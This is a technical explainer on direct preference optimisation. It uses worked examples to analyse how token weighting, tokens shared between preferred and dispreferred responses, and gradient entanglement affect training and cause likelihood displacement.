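# Token re-weighting in direct preference optimisation: the problem of similar tokens in preferred and dispreferred responses

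## How DPO turns one judgement into a push on every token

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A developer collects prompts, obtains two responses to each, and records which one a judge (a person or another model) prefers. Training then makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then has the language model write new responses and reinforces those with a high predicted reward. DPO in its original form skips both steps and trains directly on a fixed set of pairs, with a single loss function (a number that training tries to make small).

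Judges compare whole responses, but a language model produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. DPO applies each judgement to every token, pushing up the probability of those in the preferred response and pushing down the probability of those in the other. Two answers to the same question usually share much of their wording, so training pushes some words both ways. Several research groups have proposed giving tokens different weights instead, but they disagree on whether a token with a close match in the other response should get less weight or more. Choosing between their proposals requires the exact form of the loss.

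The question matters in practice because developers still use DPO. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning version of their open model with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO on pairs for 200,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) released a 70-billion-parameter model straight from its DPO stage. *Jais 2* (2026), *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also describe training with a DPO stage.

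### From a preference to a loss

Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" The preferred or chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The dispreferred or rejected response is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The prompt and the two responses together make up a preference pair. A second version of the rejected response contains the same mistake in a different word order: "Sydney is the capital of Australia." If each word and each full stop counts as one token, all three sentences have seven tokens. (Real tokenisers sometimes cut a name like Canberra into pieces, which changes nothing important here.)

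DPO uses two copies of the model. Training changes one, while the other, the reference model, stays frozen, usually as it was after supervised fine-tuning. DPO uses the reference model as a baseline to measure how much more or less probable a response has become since training began.

The loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward and the judge prefers the first response over the second with probability σ(first reward − second reward). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. RLHF estimates these rewards, then looks for a model that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues started from the known solution to this second step. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β),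 then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The constant β sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference.

Solving that relation for the reward gives β times the log of the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the extra term drops out of the difference between their rewards. What remains is a formula for the judge's preference that contains only the two models' probabilities, and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm. With P for the trained model and R for the reference model:

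loss = −log σ( β × [ log P(chosen)/R(chosen) − log P(rejected)/R(rejected) ] )

The expression in square brackets is the margin. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

To get from responses to tokens takes only the chain rule of probability. A language model assigns each token a probability given its context, meaning the prompt and the earlier tokens of the same response, and the probability of the whole response is the product of these. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Write c₁ for the token log-ratio of the first chosen token, that is, log P(token | context) − log R(token | context), and so on up to cₘ; write r₁ to rₙ for the tokens of the rejected response. Then:

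margin = (c₁ + … + cₘ) − (r₁ + … + rₙ)

The loss does not depend on how a response's total is distributed across its tokens. If the chosen response has a total of +2, the loss is the same whether "Canberra" contributes all of it or seven tokens contribute two sevenths each. The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' totals, so it falls whenever the margin grows, even if the chosen response becomes less probable. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports this drop in probability during training.

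### The same coefficient for every token

Training moves the model's parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss (the list of its slopes, one for each parameter). The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and here z is β times the margin, which brings in a factor of β. The reference model is frozen and contributes no slope, so only the trained model's log-probabilities are left:

gradient = −β σ(−β × margin) × [ Σ ∇log P(chosen token | context) − Σ ∇log P(rejected token | context) ]

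∇log P(token | context) is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that token's log-probability fastest. Training steps against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign in front, so the step adds each chosen token's direction and subtracts each rejected token's. The factor β σ(−β × margin) depends on the pair as a whole, so it is the same for every token in both responses.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the token log-ratios add up to +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times (e²) as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times (e⁻¹). The margin is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the common coefficient is 0.1 × σ(−0.3), or about 0.043.

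In the Australia pair, DPO applies fourteen pushes, seven with a coefficient of +0.043 and seven with −0.043. "Canberra" gets the positive coefficient and "Sydney" the negative one, as one would want. But because the single judgement doesn't identify which word was wrong, the full stop after "Canberra" gets the same coefficient as the city's name, and "of" gets +0.043 in one response and −0.043 in the other.

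The coefficient changes from pair to pair and over the course of training. When training starts, the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the coefficient is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. At a margin of 30 it has shrunk to about 0.005, so a pair that the model already separates well has little further effect on it. At a margin of −30 it would be 0.095. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also tried a version without this weighting, which raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. On summarisation it produced mostly meaningless text, in one sample repeating the word "when" over and over.

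DPO can learn which tokens matter even with equal coefficients. The original derivation treats a whole response as one decision, but in *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same loss with each token as a separate decision, and argued that a DPO-trained model can assign credit to individual tokens. The coefficients are equal within a single step on a single pair, but the pushes add up over many pairs. The probability of a token that mostly appears in chosen responses will therefore tend to change differently from that of a token that appears equally in chosen and rejected responses. The case for token weights has to be that they help the model distinguish tokens faster or with less damage during training.

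### Input embeddings, hidden states and output vectors

Proposals that weight tokens by similarity need a way to measure it. Similarity can be measured in several ways with a language model. All of them use vectors (long lists of numbers), but the vectors hold different information.

The input embedding is the vector that the model looks up for a token before doing anything else. It is the same wherever the token occurs, so "Australia" has the same input embedding in all three sentences of the example. Near-synonyms such as "big" and "large" tend to have similar input embeddings, so comparing these vectors is a test for similar wording that takes little compute. However, *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) points out that input embeddings ignore context.

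The hidden state at a position is what the model's layers compute from the token there and the tokens before it. "Australia" follows "The capital of" in the chosen response but "Sydney is the capital of" in the reordered rejected response, so its hidden state differs between the two. The first rejected response has the same words as the chosen one up to "is", so the hidden states are also the same up to that point.

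The model predicts each token from the hidden state at the position before it. For example, it predicts "Canberra" from the hidden state at "is". The hidden state at "Canberra" already contains the answer, and the model uses it to predict the full stop.

To make that prediction, the model uses the third kind of vector, the output vector or unembedding, which every token in the vocabulary has. (Some models use the same table of vectors for input and output.) The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by each output vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives the next-token probabilities. At "is", the model scores "Canberra" and "Sydney" using the same hidden state, and the token with the higher score gets the higher probability.

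An equal coefficient does not push every token's score equally. To raise the log-probability of a token with probability p, the gradient raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. The absolute sizes of these changes add up to 2(1 − p), a quantity that Dutulescu and colleagues use in their method. Suppose the model gives "of" a probability of 0.98 after "The capital", and "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 after "is". The totals are 0.04 and 1. Multiplied by the earlier coefficient of 0.043, they give a push on the scores of about 0.002 for "of" and 0.043 for "Canberra", a ratio of 25. Even without added weights, then, grammatical filler that the model predicts with near certainty has little effect in DPO, so the complaint that DPO treats all tokens equally is accurate only for the coefficient.

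### What a token weight changes

A token weight is a number that multiplies one token's log-ratio in the loss. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, wrote down the general form, in which each chosen token has a weight w and each rejected token a weight v:

weighted margin = (w₁c₁ + … + wₘcₘ) − (v₁r₁ + … + vₙrₙ)

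The rest of the loss is unchanged, and standard DPO is the case in which every weight is 1. If training treats the weights as constants, each token's coefficient in the gradient becomes its own weight times a shared factor, β σ(−β × weighted margin). This factor differs a little from the one in standard DPO because it uses the weighted margin.

The second effect is usually small for a single token. Suppose the totals are still +2 and −1, and "Australia" contributes −0.2 to the total of the reordered rejected response. Giving that token a weight of 0 changes the rejected total to −0.8 and reduces the margin from 3 to 2.8. "Australia" in the rejected response then receives no direct push, and the coefficient for the thirteen other tokens rises from 0.0426 to 0.0430.

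If every token has a weight of 0.5, the loss is exactly that of standard DPO with β halved, because the factor of one half can multiply either β or the log-ratios. A scheme that gives most tokens weights below 1 therefore also weakens the constraint to stay near the reference model, and this alone might explain an improvement over DPO. A fair experiment has to test standard DPO at several values of β.

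Token weights can depend on response length instead of similarity. A common variant divides each response's summed log-ratio by its number of tokens, which gives every token a weight of 1/length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives this as the setting for the OLMo models, with β = 5 in an experiment on OLMo 2. Dividing by length offsets the large β. In a 50-token response, β times the weight is 5/50 = 0.1 per token, the same as the default in standard DPO; in a 500-token response it is 0.01. Tokens in the same response still share one coefficient, but the chosen and rejected responses have different coefficients if their lengths differ.

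### How researchers measure the results

Most experiments on token weights report either a win rate or accuracy. In AlpacaEval 2, which Li and colleagues used, an AI judge compares the model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins after a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard uses the same kind of pairwise judging on harder user prompts. Accuracy is measured on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or code that has to pass tests. Win rates from different papers are hard to compare when the judges differ. Xu and colleagues ran AlpacaEval with a Llama model as judge, and warn that scores from a substitute judge are not directly comparable with those on the original leaderboard.

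The same training can also move the two kinds of score in different directions. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model of Ettinger and colleagues, the DPO stage raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 43.9 to 50.6 per cent and accuracy on the LiveCodeBench programming tasks from 67.8 to 75.1 per cent. Accuracy fell from 94.4 to 92.4 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9 to 75.9 per cent on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions.

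## What happens to a token that appears in both responses

In the Australia example, both rejected versions share most of their words with the chosen response, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The first version, "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", shares six of its seven tokens. The second, "Sydney is the capital of Australia.", shares five, or six ignoring capitalisation. Under DPO, ten of the fourteen pushes cancel exactly with the first version, but none do with the second. The difference comes from the context in which each shared token appears.

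### The same token in the same context

The token "of" appears in both the chosen response and the first rejected version. In both cases the model predicts it from the prompt followed by "The capital", so it has the same probability and the same token log-ratio. If the log-ratio is +0.3, "of" adds 0.3 to both the chosen and rejected totals, and the margin doesn't change. Its contributions to the gradient also cancel, because DPO adds the direction that makes "of" more probable after "The capital" and then subtracts the same direction.

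*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that every token before the first position where the responses differ drops out of the DPO gradient. If two responses open with the same 200 tokens, the loss and gradient are exactly what they would be if those tokens belonged to the prompt.

The cancellation removes the direct push on a token, but the token's probability can still change. For a simplified model in which training adjusts the scores at each position directly, Yuan and colleagues proved that tokens before the first difference keep their probabilities after a training step. In a real model, the pushes on "Canberra" and "Sydney" change parameters that the model also uses to predict "of", so the probability of "of" can shift.

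Fodeh and colleagues regard the cancellation as a gap in DPO. Suppose the model gives "capital" a probability of only 0.3 after "The". If both responses begin with "The capital", DPO does nothing to correct this. Fodeh and colleagues therefore add a separate term to the loss that raises the probability of tokens in the chosen response that the model is unsure about. This may well be useful, but the extra signal doesn't come from the comparison, because a judge who prefers one of two responses with the same opening reveals nothing about the opening. Raising the opening's probability assumes that the chosen response is worth imitating word for word, as supervised fine-tuning does.

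Token weights make no difference here as long as they are equal in both responses. If "of" has a weight of 0.2 in each, it contributes 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 to the margin, which is still zero. But if its weight is 0.2 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one, the net weight is −0.3, and training makes "of" less probable after "The capital" even though both responses contain it there. If the weights are swapped, training makes "of" more probable, as supervised fine-tuning would.

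Dividing by length also leaves a net push on shared tokens when the two responses differ in length. If the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their weights are 0.02 and 0.01, so every token in a shared opening gets a net upward push with weight 0.01. If the chosen response is longer, the net push is downward. The two pushes cancel exactly in standard DPO, and a weighting scheme preserves this only if it gives both copies of a token the same weight.

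### The same token in different contexts

Shared tokens cancel exactly only before the first token that differs. In the first rejected version, only the full stop comes after that token. In the reordered version, the first token differs, so every shared token has a different context in each response.

"Capital" follows "The" in the chosen response and "Sydney is the" in the reordered one, so the model assigns it a separate probability in each context. DPO raises the first and lowers the second. These changes are logically compatible, and they interfere only because the model computes both probabilities with the same parameters.

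The following invented example tracks only one of the shared parameters, the output vector of "capital", and uses hidden states with two entries instead of the usual thousands. The hidden state is (1, 0) in the chosen context and (0.8, 0.6) in the rejected one. Both vectors have length 1. Their inner product, calculated in the same way as a token's score, is 0.8, so they point in similar directions.

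The direction in which the output vector has to move to raise a token's log-probability is (1 − probability) × hidden state, a formula that Yuan and colleagues derive for a model's last layer. Suppose "capital" has a probability of 0.3 in both contexts. The chosen response then contributes 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0), and the rejected response contributes 0.7 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.56, 0.42). DPO adds the first and subtracts the second:

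(0.7, 0) − (0.56, 0.42) = (0.14, −0.42)

The learning rate and the coefficient shared by all tokens in the pair would shrink this step but not change its direction. The step changes the score of "capital" in each context by its dot product with that context's hidden state. In the chosen context, the score changes by 0.14 × 1 − 0.42 × 0 = 0.14. In the rejected context, it changes by 0.14 × 0.8 − 0.42 × 0.6 = −0.14. The updates from the two responses mostly cancel, since the chosen response alone would have raised the score in its own context by 0.7. The remaining update still raises the score in the chosen context and lowers it in the rejected one, as DPO intends.

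"Australia" is a harder case. Suppose that, in answering a question about Australia, the model gives this token a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of" but only 0.3 after "Sydney is the capital of", where "New South Wales" is a good alternative. With the same two hidden states, the chosen response now contributes 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 0), while the rejected response still contributes (0.56, 0.42). The step is (−0.46, −0.42), so the score of "Australia" falls by 0.46 in the chosen context and by 0.62 in the rejected one. DPO has widened the gap between the contexts as it should, but it has also lowered the score of a correct word in the chosen response.

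| Probability in chosen context | Probability in rejected context | Step | Score change in chosen context | Score change in rejected context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | (0.14, −0.42) | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | (−0.46, −0.42) | −0.46 | −0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | (0.62, −0.06) | +0.62 | +0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | (−0.04, −0.48) | −0.04 | −0.32 |

If p is the token's probability in the chosen context and q is its probability in the rejected one, its score in the chosen context changes by (1 − p) − 0.8 × (1 − q), where 0.8 is the inner product of the hidden states. The score falls when the second term is larger than the first. If q is 0.3, this happens when p exceeds 0.44. If the hidden states were less alike, with an inner product of 0.2, p would have to exceed 0.86. At an inner product of zero, the rejected response does not affect the score in the chosen context, so the score always rises.

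The last row of the table shows that a harmless case can become harmful during training. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.3 in both contexts, and DPO moves the probabilities apart, as intended, to 0.4 in the chosen context and 0.2 in the rejected one. If the hidden states have stayed the same, the token's score in the chosen context has gone from rising to falling. This happens because the upward push weakens as the token becomes more probable in the chosen response, while the downward push strengthens as it becomes less probable in the rejected one. The growing margin eventually shrinks both pushes, but the margin depends on the whole pair of responses, not on this token alone.

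A lower score doesn't always mean a lower probability, because training also moves the output vectors of the other tokens. In a vocabulary of only two words, accounting for the other word's vector doesn't change whether the token's probability rises or falls. Per unit of step size, the token's log-probability in the chosen context changes by about +0.20 when its probability is 0.3 in both contexts, and by about −0.09 when its probability is 0.9 in the chosen context and 0.3 in the rejected one. In a real vocabulary, the changes also depend on which other tokens are likely at that position in each context.

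Yuan and colleagues proved a more general result. They considered two responses that differ in a single token partway through. They assumed that every later token is at least as probable in the chosen context as in the rejected one, and that every competing token is at most as probable there. After one step of DPO, the chosen token at the point of difference becomes more probable, but the shared tokens after it become less probable in the chosen response or stay the same.

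Their calculation in effect treats the scores in the two contexts as the same adjustable numbers, which corresponds to an inner product of 1 in the example above. This is the strongest possible interference, so the theorem gives the direction of the effect for very similar contexts and probably overstates the effect for others. The result also depends on the assumption about the probabilities, because a shared token that is more probable in the rejected context, as in the third row of the table, gains probability in the chosen response.

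Measured gradients show the overlap that both calculations depend on. Yuan and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. In one dataset, the chosen response was "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected response replaced "positive" with "negative" (or the reverse, depending on the message). For one such pair, they computed the gradient of each token's log-probability and compared the gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between "positive" and "negative" was below zero. It was much higher for the identical tokens, and close to 1 for some of them.

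The similarity for "It has a" must be exactly 1 because the contexts are the same, so only the high similarity after the responses diverge is informative. But cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, which determine whether a shared token's score falls. In the table, the score in the chosen context rises in two rows and falls in the other two, although the two gradients on the output vector have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in every row.

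### The argument that shared content is "ambiguous"

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, argue that shared tokens hold DPO back. (This is a different group from Li, Huzhang and colleagues, who wrote down the general form of a weighted margin.) They define "ambiguous" content as identical or semantically similar content in the two responses, which includes near-synonyms, although their mathematical argument is about identical tokens. It goes as follows:

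1. The chosen and rejected responses contain the same token, each time in its own context.
2. The loss therefore contains the difference between the token's two log-probabilities, and training pushes one up and the other down.
3. The model uses the same parameters for both predictions, so it has to make the token more and less probable at the same time, and the two gradient signals may cancel.
4. When the contexts are similar or identical, the two gradients are almost equal, and the token's contribution to the total gradient is close to zero.
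5. DPO therefore struggles to update the parameters at shared tokens, which could slow down training and weaken the model's ability to tell the two responses apart.

The DPO loss pushes a shared token's probability up in the context of the preferred response and down in the context of the dispreferred one. In the "capital" example, a single step achieved both changes, so the claim that the model has to make one token more and less probable at the same time is too strong. The two changes conflict only to the extent that the contexts produce similar hidden states (or, in the rest of the network, similar gradients).

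The approximation that gives the near-zero gradient is correct when the contexts are nearly the same. It shows that DPO learns little from such a token, but not that the token interferes with anything else. If the token's two gradients cancel, the total gradient is what it would be without the token, and the updates to "Canberra" and "Sydney" are unchanged. The shared opening of the first rejected version is the limiting case, where the contexts are identical and the shared tokens do no harm. A token can only do damage if its two gradients are unequal while the contexts are still related, as with "Australia" at 0.9 and 0.3. The argument of Li, Yin and colleagues relies on near-equality, which excludes that case.

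The same reasoning raises a problem for the proposed remedy, which is to give ambiguous tokens less weight. If a token's contribution is already close to zero, multiplying both halves by a smaller weight leaves it close to zero. Down-weighting can only make a difference for tokens whose gradients don't cancel. It would then reduce the damage to "Australia", but also the useful separation that DPO achieved for "capital". The mathematical argument doesn't show which effect is larger. A later section examines how well the remedy works.

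A better version of the claim about lost signal is that DPO is slow to teach a model that the same token is right in one context and wrong in a very similar one. In the output-vector example, each step widens the gap between the token's scores in the two contexts by (1 − inner product) × [(1 − p) + (1 − q)]. With an inner product of 0.8 and both probabilities at 0.3, this is 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. If the hidden states were almost the same, with an inner product of 0.99, it would be 0.014, a twentieth as much.

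This slowness matters only if the model should treat the token differently in the two contexts. "Australia" after "Sydney is the capital of" completes a false statement, so the model should learn to make it less likely there. The full stop after "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is no worse than the one after "Canberra", so the model shouldn't learn to treat them differently. Cancellation is useful for tokens like this because it prevents the preference between cities from affecting the punctuation.

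Li, Yin and colleagues claim in their abstract only that ambiguous content "may potentially introduce ambiguities" and so degrade performance. They list the lack of a more rigorous theoretical and experimental analysis as a limitation of the work. Their ideal analysis would track the gradients of ambiguous content during training and combine the observations with theory, but they leave this to future work.

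### How much text real pairs share

How often this happens depends on how many tokens the paired responses share in real preference data. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, counted shared tokens in two common datasets. A token counts as shared if it occurs in both responses, at any position. In HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements on chatbot answers published by Anthropic, 69 distinct tokens made up 55.1 per cent of all response text and 85.9 per cent of the shared tokens. In a version of UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and answers for preference training, 52 distinct tokens made up 37.6 per cent of the text and 49.0 per cent of the shared tokens.

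These figures show what the overlap consists of and set an upper limit on its size, but they don't give the size itself. In HH-RLHF, the 69 frequent tokens make up 55.1 per cent of the text, so they can't contribute more than that to the overlap. If they account for 85.9 per cent of the overlap, the whole overlap is at most 55.1/85.9, or about 64 per cent of the text. The same calculation gives at most 77 per cent for UltraFeedback. The real figures could be much lower.

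The frequent tokens are mostly words such as "the", "and", "of" and "to", punctuation, line breaks, digits and formatting marks. They occur about equally often in chosen and rejected responses. Saini and colleagues measured this by dividing the difference between a token's frequencies in chosen and rejected responses by the sum of those frequencies. In UltraFeedback, the result averaged 0.015 for the frequent tokens and 0.075 for random selections of tokens that made up the same amount of text.

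Any signal DPO loses at these tokens may be small. Saini and colleagues tested this with PairRM, an existing model that ranks pairs of responses. On complete responses from HH-RLHF, PairRM's ranking matched the human judgement in 67.8 per cent of cases. With only the frequent tokens, agreement fell to 51.7 per cent, barely better than guessing. With the frequent tokens removed, it was 61.4 per cent, compared with 56.7 per cent after random deletion of the same number of tokens. Testing function words and commas on their own does not fairly measure what they contribute in a sentence. Saini and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that editing destroys context and coherence. The comparison with random deletion is more convincing, because both versions are damaged text of the same length.

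They also compared the gradients of whole chosen and rejected responses at several points during DPO training. When they left frequent tokens out of the calculation but kept them in the context, the cosine similarity between the two gradients fell at every point they measured. Frequent tokens are thus one source of the similarity. This is limited evidence that they harm training, because tokens in a shared opening also raise the cosine similarity, and DPO cancels their gradients exactly. Giving those tokens zero weight in both responses changes the measured similarity but not the training step, so masking frequent tokens can affect training only through those whose contexts differ.

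Some preference data has far more overlap by design. Fodeh and colleagues train models to extract information from patients' messages and scientific text as JSON records. They build most of the rejected responses by changing a label or link in the correct response, or by adding or deleting a record. Only 20.0 per cent of the tokens in the correct outputs for the patient messages, and 13.4 per cent for the scientific text, directly determine whether the answer is right. The rest are tokens such as brackets, quotation marks and field names.

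If the error is in the first of ten records, the other nine are identical in both responses but have different contexts, so their pushes cancel only in part. This leaves many small remainders at tokens that have nothing to do with the error, which Fodeh and colleagues call gradient dilution. They measured how the gradient is distributed in training and found that, in standard DPO and several variants, a visible part of it falls on brackets and other formatting. They also point out that the number of tokens before the first difference, which cancel exactly, depends on the task and the format. In their counts for ordinary chatbot answers, Saini and colleagues don't separate these tokens from those that appear later in a different context.

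*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares the responses in each pair by their sentence embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text. HH-RLHF had many more pairs with similar responses than the other datasets it examined. Even in the LMSYS dataset, where the responses come from a much more diverse set of models, similar pairs outnumbered dissimilar ones. Two responses can have similar embeddings but few words in common, so these results measure similarity in meaning rather than token overlap.

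## How similar responses can make the preferred one less likely

The chosen response as a whole becomes less likely only if its shared tokens lose more probability than words like "Canberra" gain, but this often happens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training even as the loss goes down. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

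Displacement does no harm if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, for example if "Canberra is the capital of Australia." gains what "The capital of Australia is Canberra." loses. Razin and colleagues call this benign, and call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses. Whether displacement is a problem also depends on where the chosen response came from. Yuan and colleagues point out that a developer who takes chosen responses from human experts or a stronger model wants them to become more probable. If both responses come from a model still in training, it is less clear whether the chosen one should become more probable.

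### When the chosen response falls

Yuan and colleagues worked out the condition for a fall. Write a for the gradient of log P(chosen), the log-probability of the whole chosen response, and b for the gradient of log P(rejected). DPO moves the parameters by s × (a − b), where s is the learning rate times the coefficient that all tokens in the pair share. A small step changes any log-probability by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the step. This gives:

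change in log P(chosen) ≈ s × (a·a − a·b)

change in log P(rejected) ≈ s × (a·b − b·b)

Here a·a and b·b are the squared lengths of the two gradients, and a·b is their inner product. Each response's change depends on the other response's gradient through a·b, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The margin changes by the difference between the two lines, s × (a·a − 2a·b + b·b). This is s times the squared length of a − b, so it can't be negative. DPO therefore reliably widens the margin, but it makes the chosen response more likely only when a·b is smaller than a·a.

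There are three possible outcomes. The following invented numbers give one example of each, with the changes in units of s:

| a·a (chosen) | b·b (rejected) | a·b | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The first row is what a developer wants. In the second, both responses become less likely, and the margin grows only because the rejected one falls further. In the third, both become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected response is dangerous. The chosen response can't become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely. That would require a·b to exceed both squared lengths, but an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (here 2 × 3 = 6), which is never larger than the greater squared length.

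The chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine similarity of the gradients a and b exceeds the length of a divided by the length of b. In the second row, the cosine similarity is 5/6 and the ratio of lengths is 2/3. If a and b have the same length, the chosen response doesn't become less likely however similar the two responses are, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Displacement therefore requires the rejected gradient to be longer as well as similar, and Yuan and colleagues report that it often is longer. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on human comparisons of summaries, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall.

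The rejected response's gradient may be larger because the response has more tokens or because its tokens are less probable. DPO makes those tokens less probable as it trains, so displacement should begin late in training. A training curve in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) fits this. The chosen response's log-probability rises slowly at first and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout.

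Token weights change the balance between the two gradients. Suppose every rejected token in the second row gets weight v and every chosen token keeps weight 1. Apart from a small change in the shared factor, the chosen response now changes by 4 − 5v and the rejected one by 5 − 9v. With v = 0.5, the chosen response rises by 1.5, but the rejected one also rises, by 0.5. The chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if v lies between 5/9 and 4/5.

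No single value of v works for every pair, because the limits depend on the gradients. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each response's gradient by that gradient's norm. In the example this has the same effect as v = 2/3, and for any pair the result falls within the limits. However, it requires a separate gradient for each response, which ordinary DPO training doesn't compute.

### Why shared tokens raise the inner product

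Each response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the inner product a·b is a sum over all pairings of one token from the chosen response with one from the rejected response. The Australia pair has seven tokens in each response, which gives 49 pairings.

When "Canberra" is paired with "Sydney", the two gradients oppose each other. Yuan and colleagues proved this for a model that starts with its probability spread evenly over M candidate tokens, where training adjusts only the output vectors and the hidden state h stays fixed. The inner product of the gradients is then −‖h‖²/M, and the squared length of each is (1 − 1/M)‖h‖². With four candidates and an h of length 1, the inner product is −0.25 and the squared lengths are 0.75. The chosen token's log-probability rises by 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 (in units of s), and the rejected token's falls by 1.

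Identical tokens in similar contexts make the gradients of two responses more alike, because the gradients for those tokens point in nearly the same direction. If two responses differ only in that one says "Canberra" and the other "Sydney", those two words contribute one negative term to the inner product of the responses' gradients, and the shared words contribute many positive ones. The responses' gradients can therefore be very similar even though the gradients for the differing words oppose each other.

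A shared opening raises the inner product but does not by itself make displacement worse. If its gradient has a squared length of 100 and is at right angles to the other gradients, the second row of the table becomes a·a = 104, b·b = 109 and a·b = 105. The cosine similarity rises from 0.83 to 0.99, but the chosen response still changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4. In practice, the updates from later tokens also change the opening's probability. Yuan and colleagues note that this side effect is more likely to outweigh the gain at the word that differs when the opening is long.

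Their experiments with GPT-2 small isolate the effect of words that both responses share after the point where they differ. In one version of the sentiment task, the responses were "Positive" and "Negative". The other two versions added "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement" to both responses. The chosen response became more likely only in the one-word version. Its probability fell in the other two, and fell further with the longer ending. The cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients soon turned negative in the one-word version, but was positive in the others and increased with the number of shared words.

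The inner product is a good guide to what makes displacement worse, but a poor guide to the exact point at which it begins. In both versions with a shared ending, a·b stayed below the threshold, so the chosen response should have become more likely, but it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose. The formula also covers only one pair at a time, whereas training usually averages the gradients of several pairs.

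### Near-synonyms: "No" and "Never"

Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when both responses are one token long, although the theorem about "Canberra" and "Sydney" implies that it shouldn't. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They first trained each model for one pass on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to a single random prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during each run, averaged over the runs.

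| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

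When the two answers were opposites, the probability shifted to other spellings of the chosen answer, such as a lower-case version. When they were near-synonyms, some of it shifted to the opposite answer; for example, a model that learned to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to say "Yes".

The preferred token's probability did not consistently fall further when the two tokens were similar in meaning. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" fell further when paired with its opposite than "Sure" did when paired with its near-synonym. In Gemma-2B, the two falls were almost the same size. The fall was larger for the near-synonyms only in OLMo-1B. In these examples, meaning affected where the probability went more than how much the preferred token lost.

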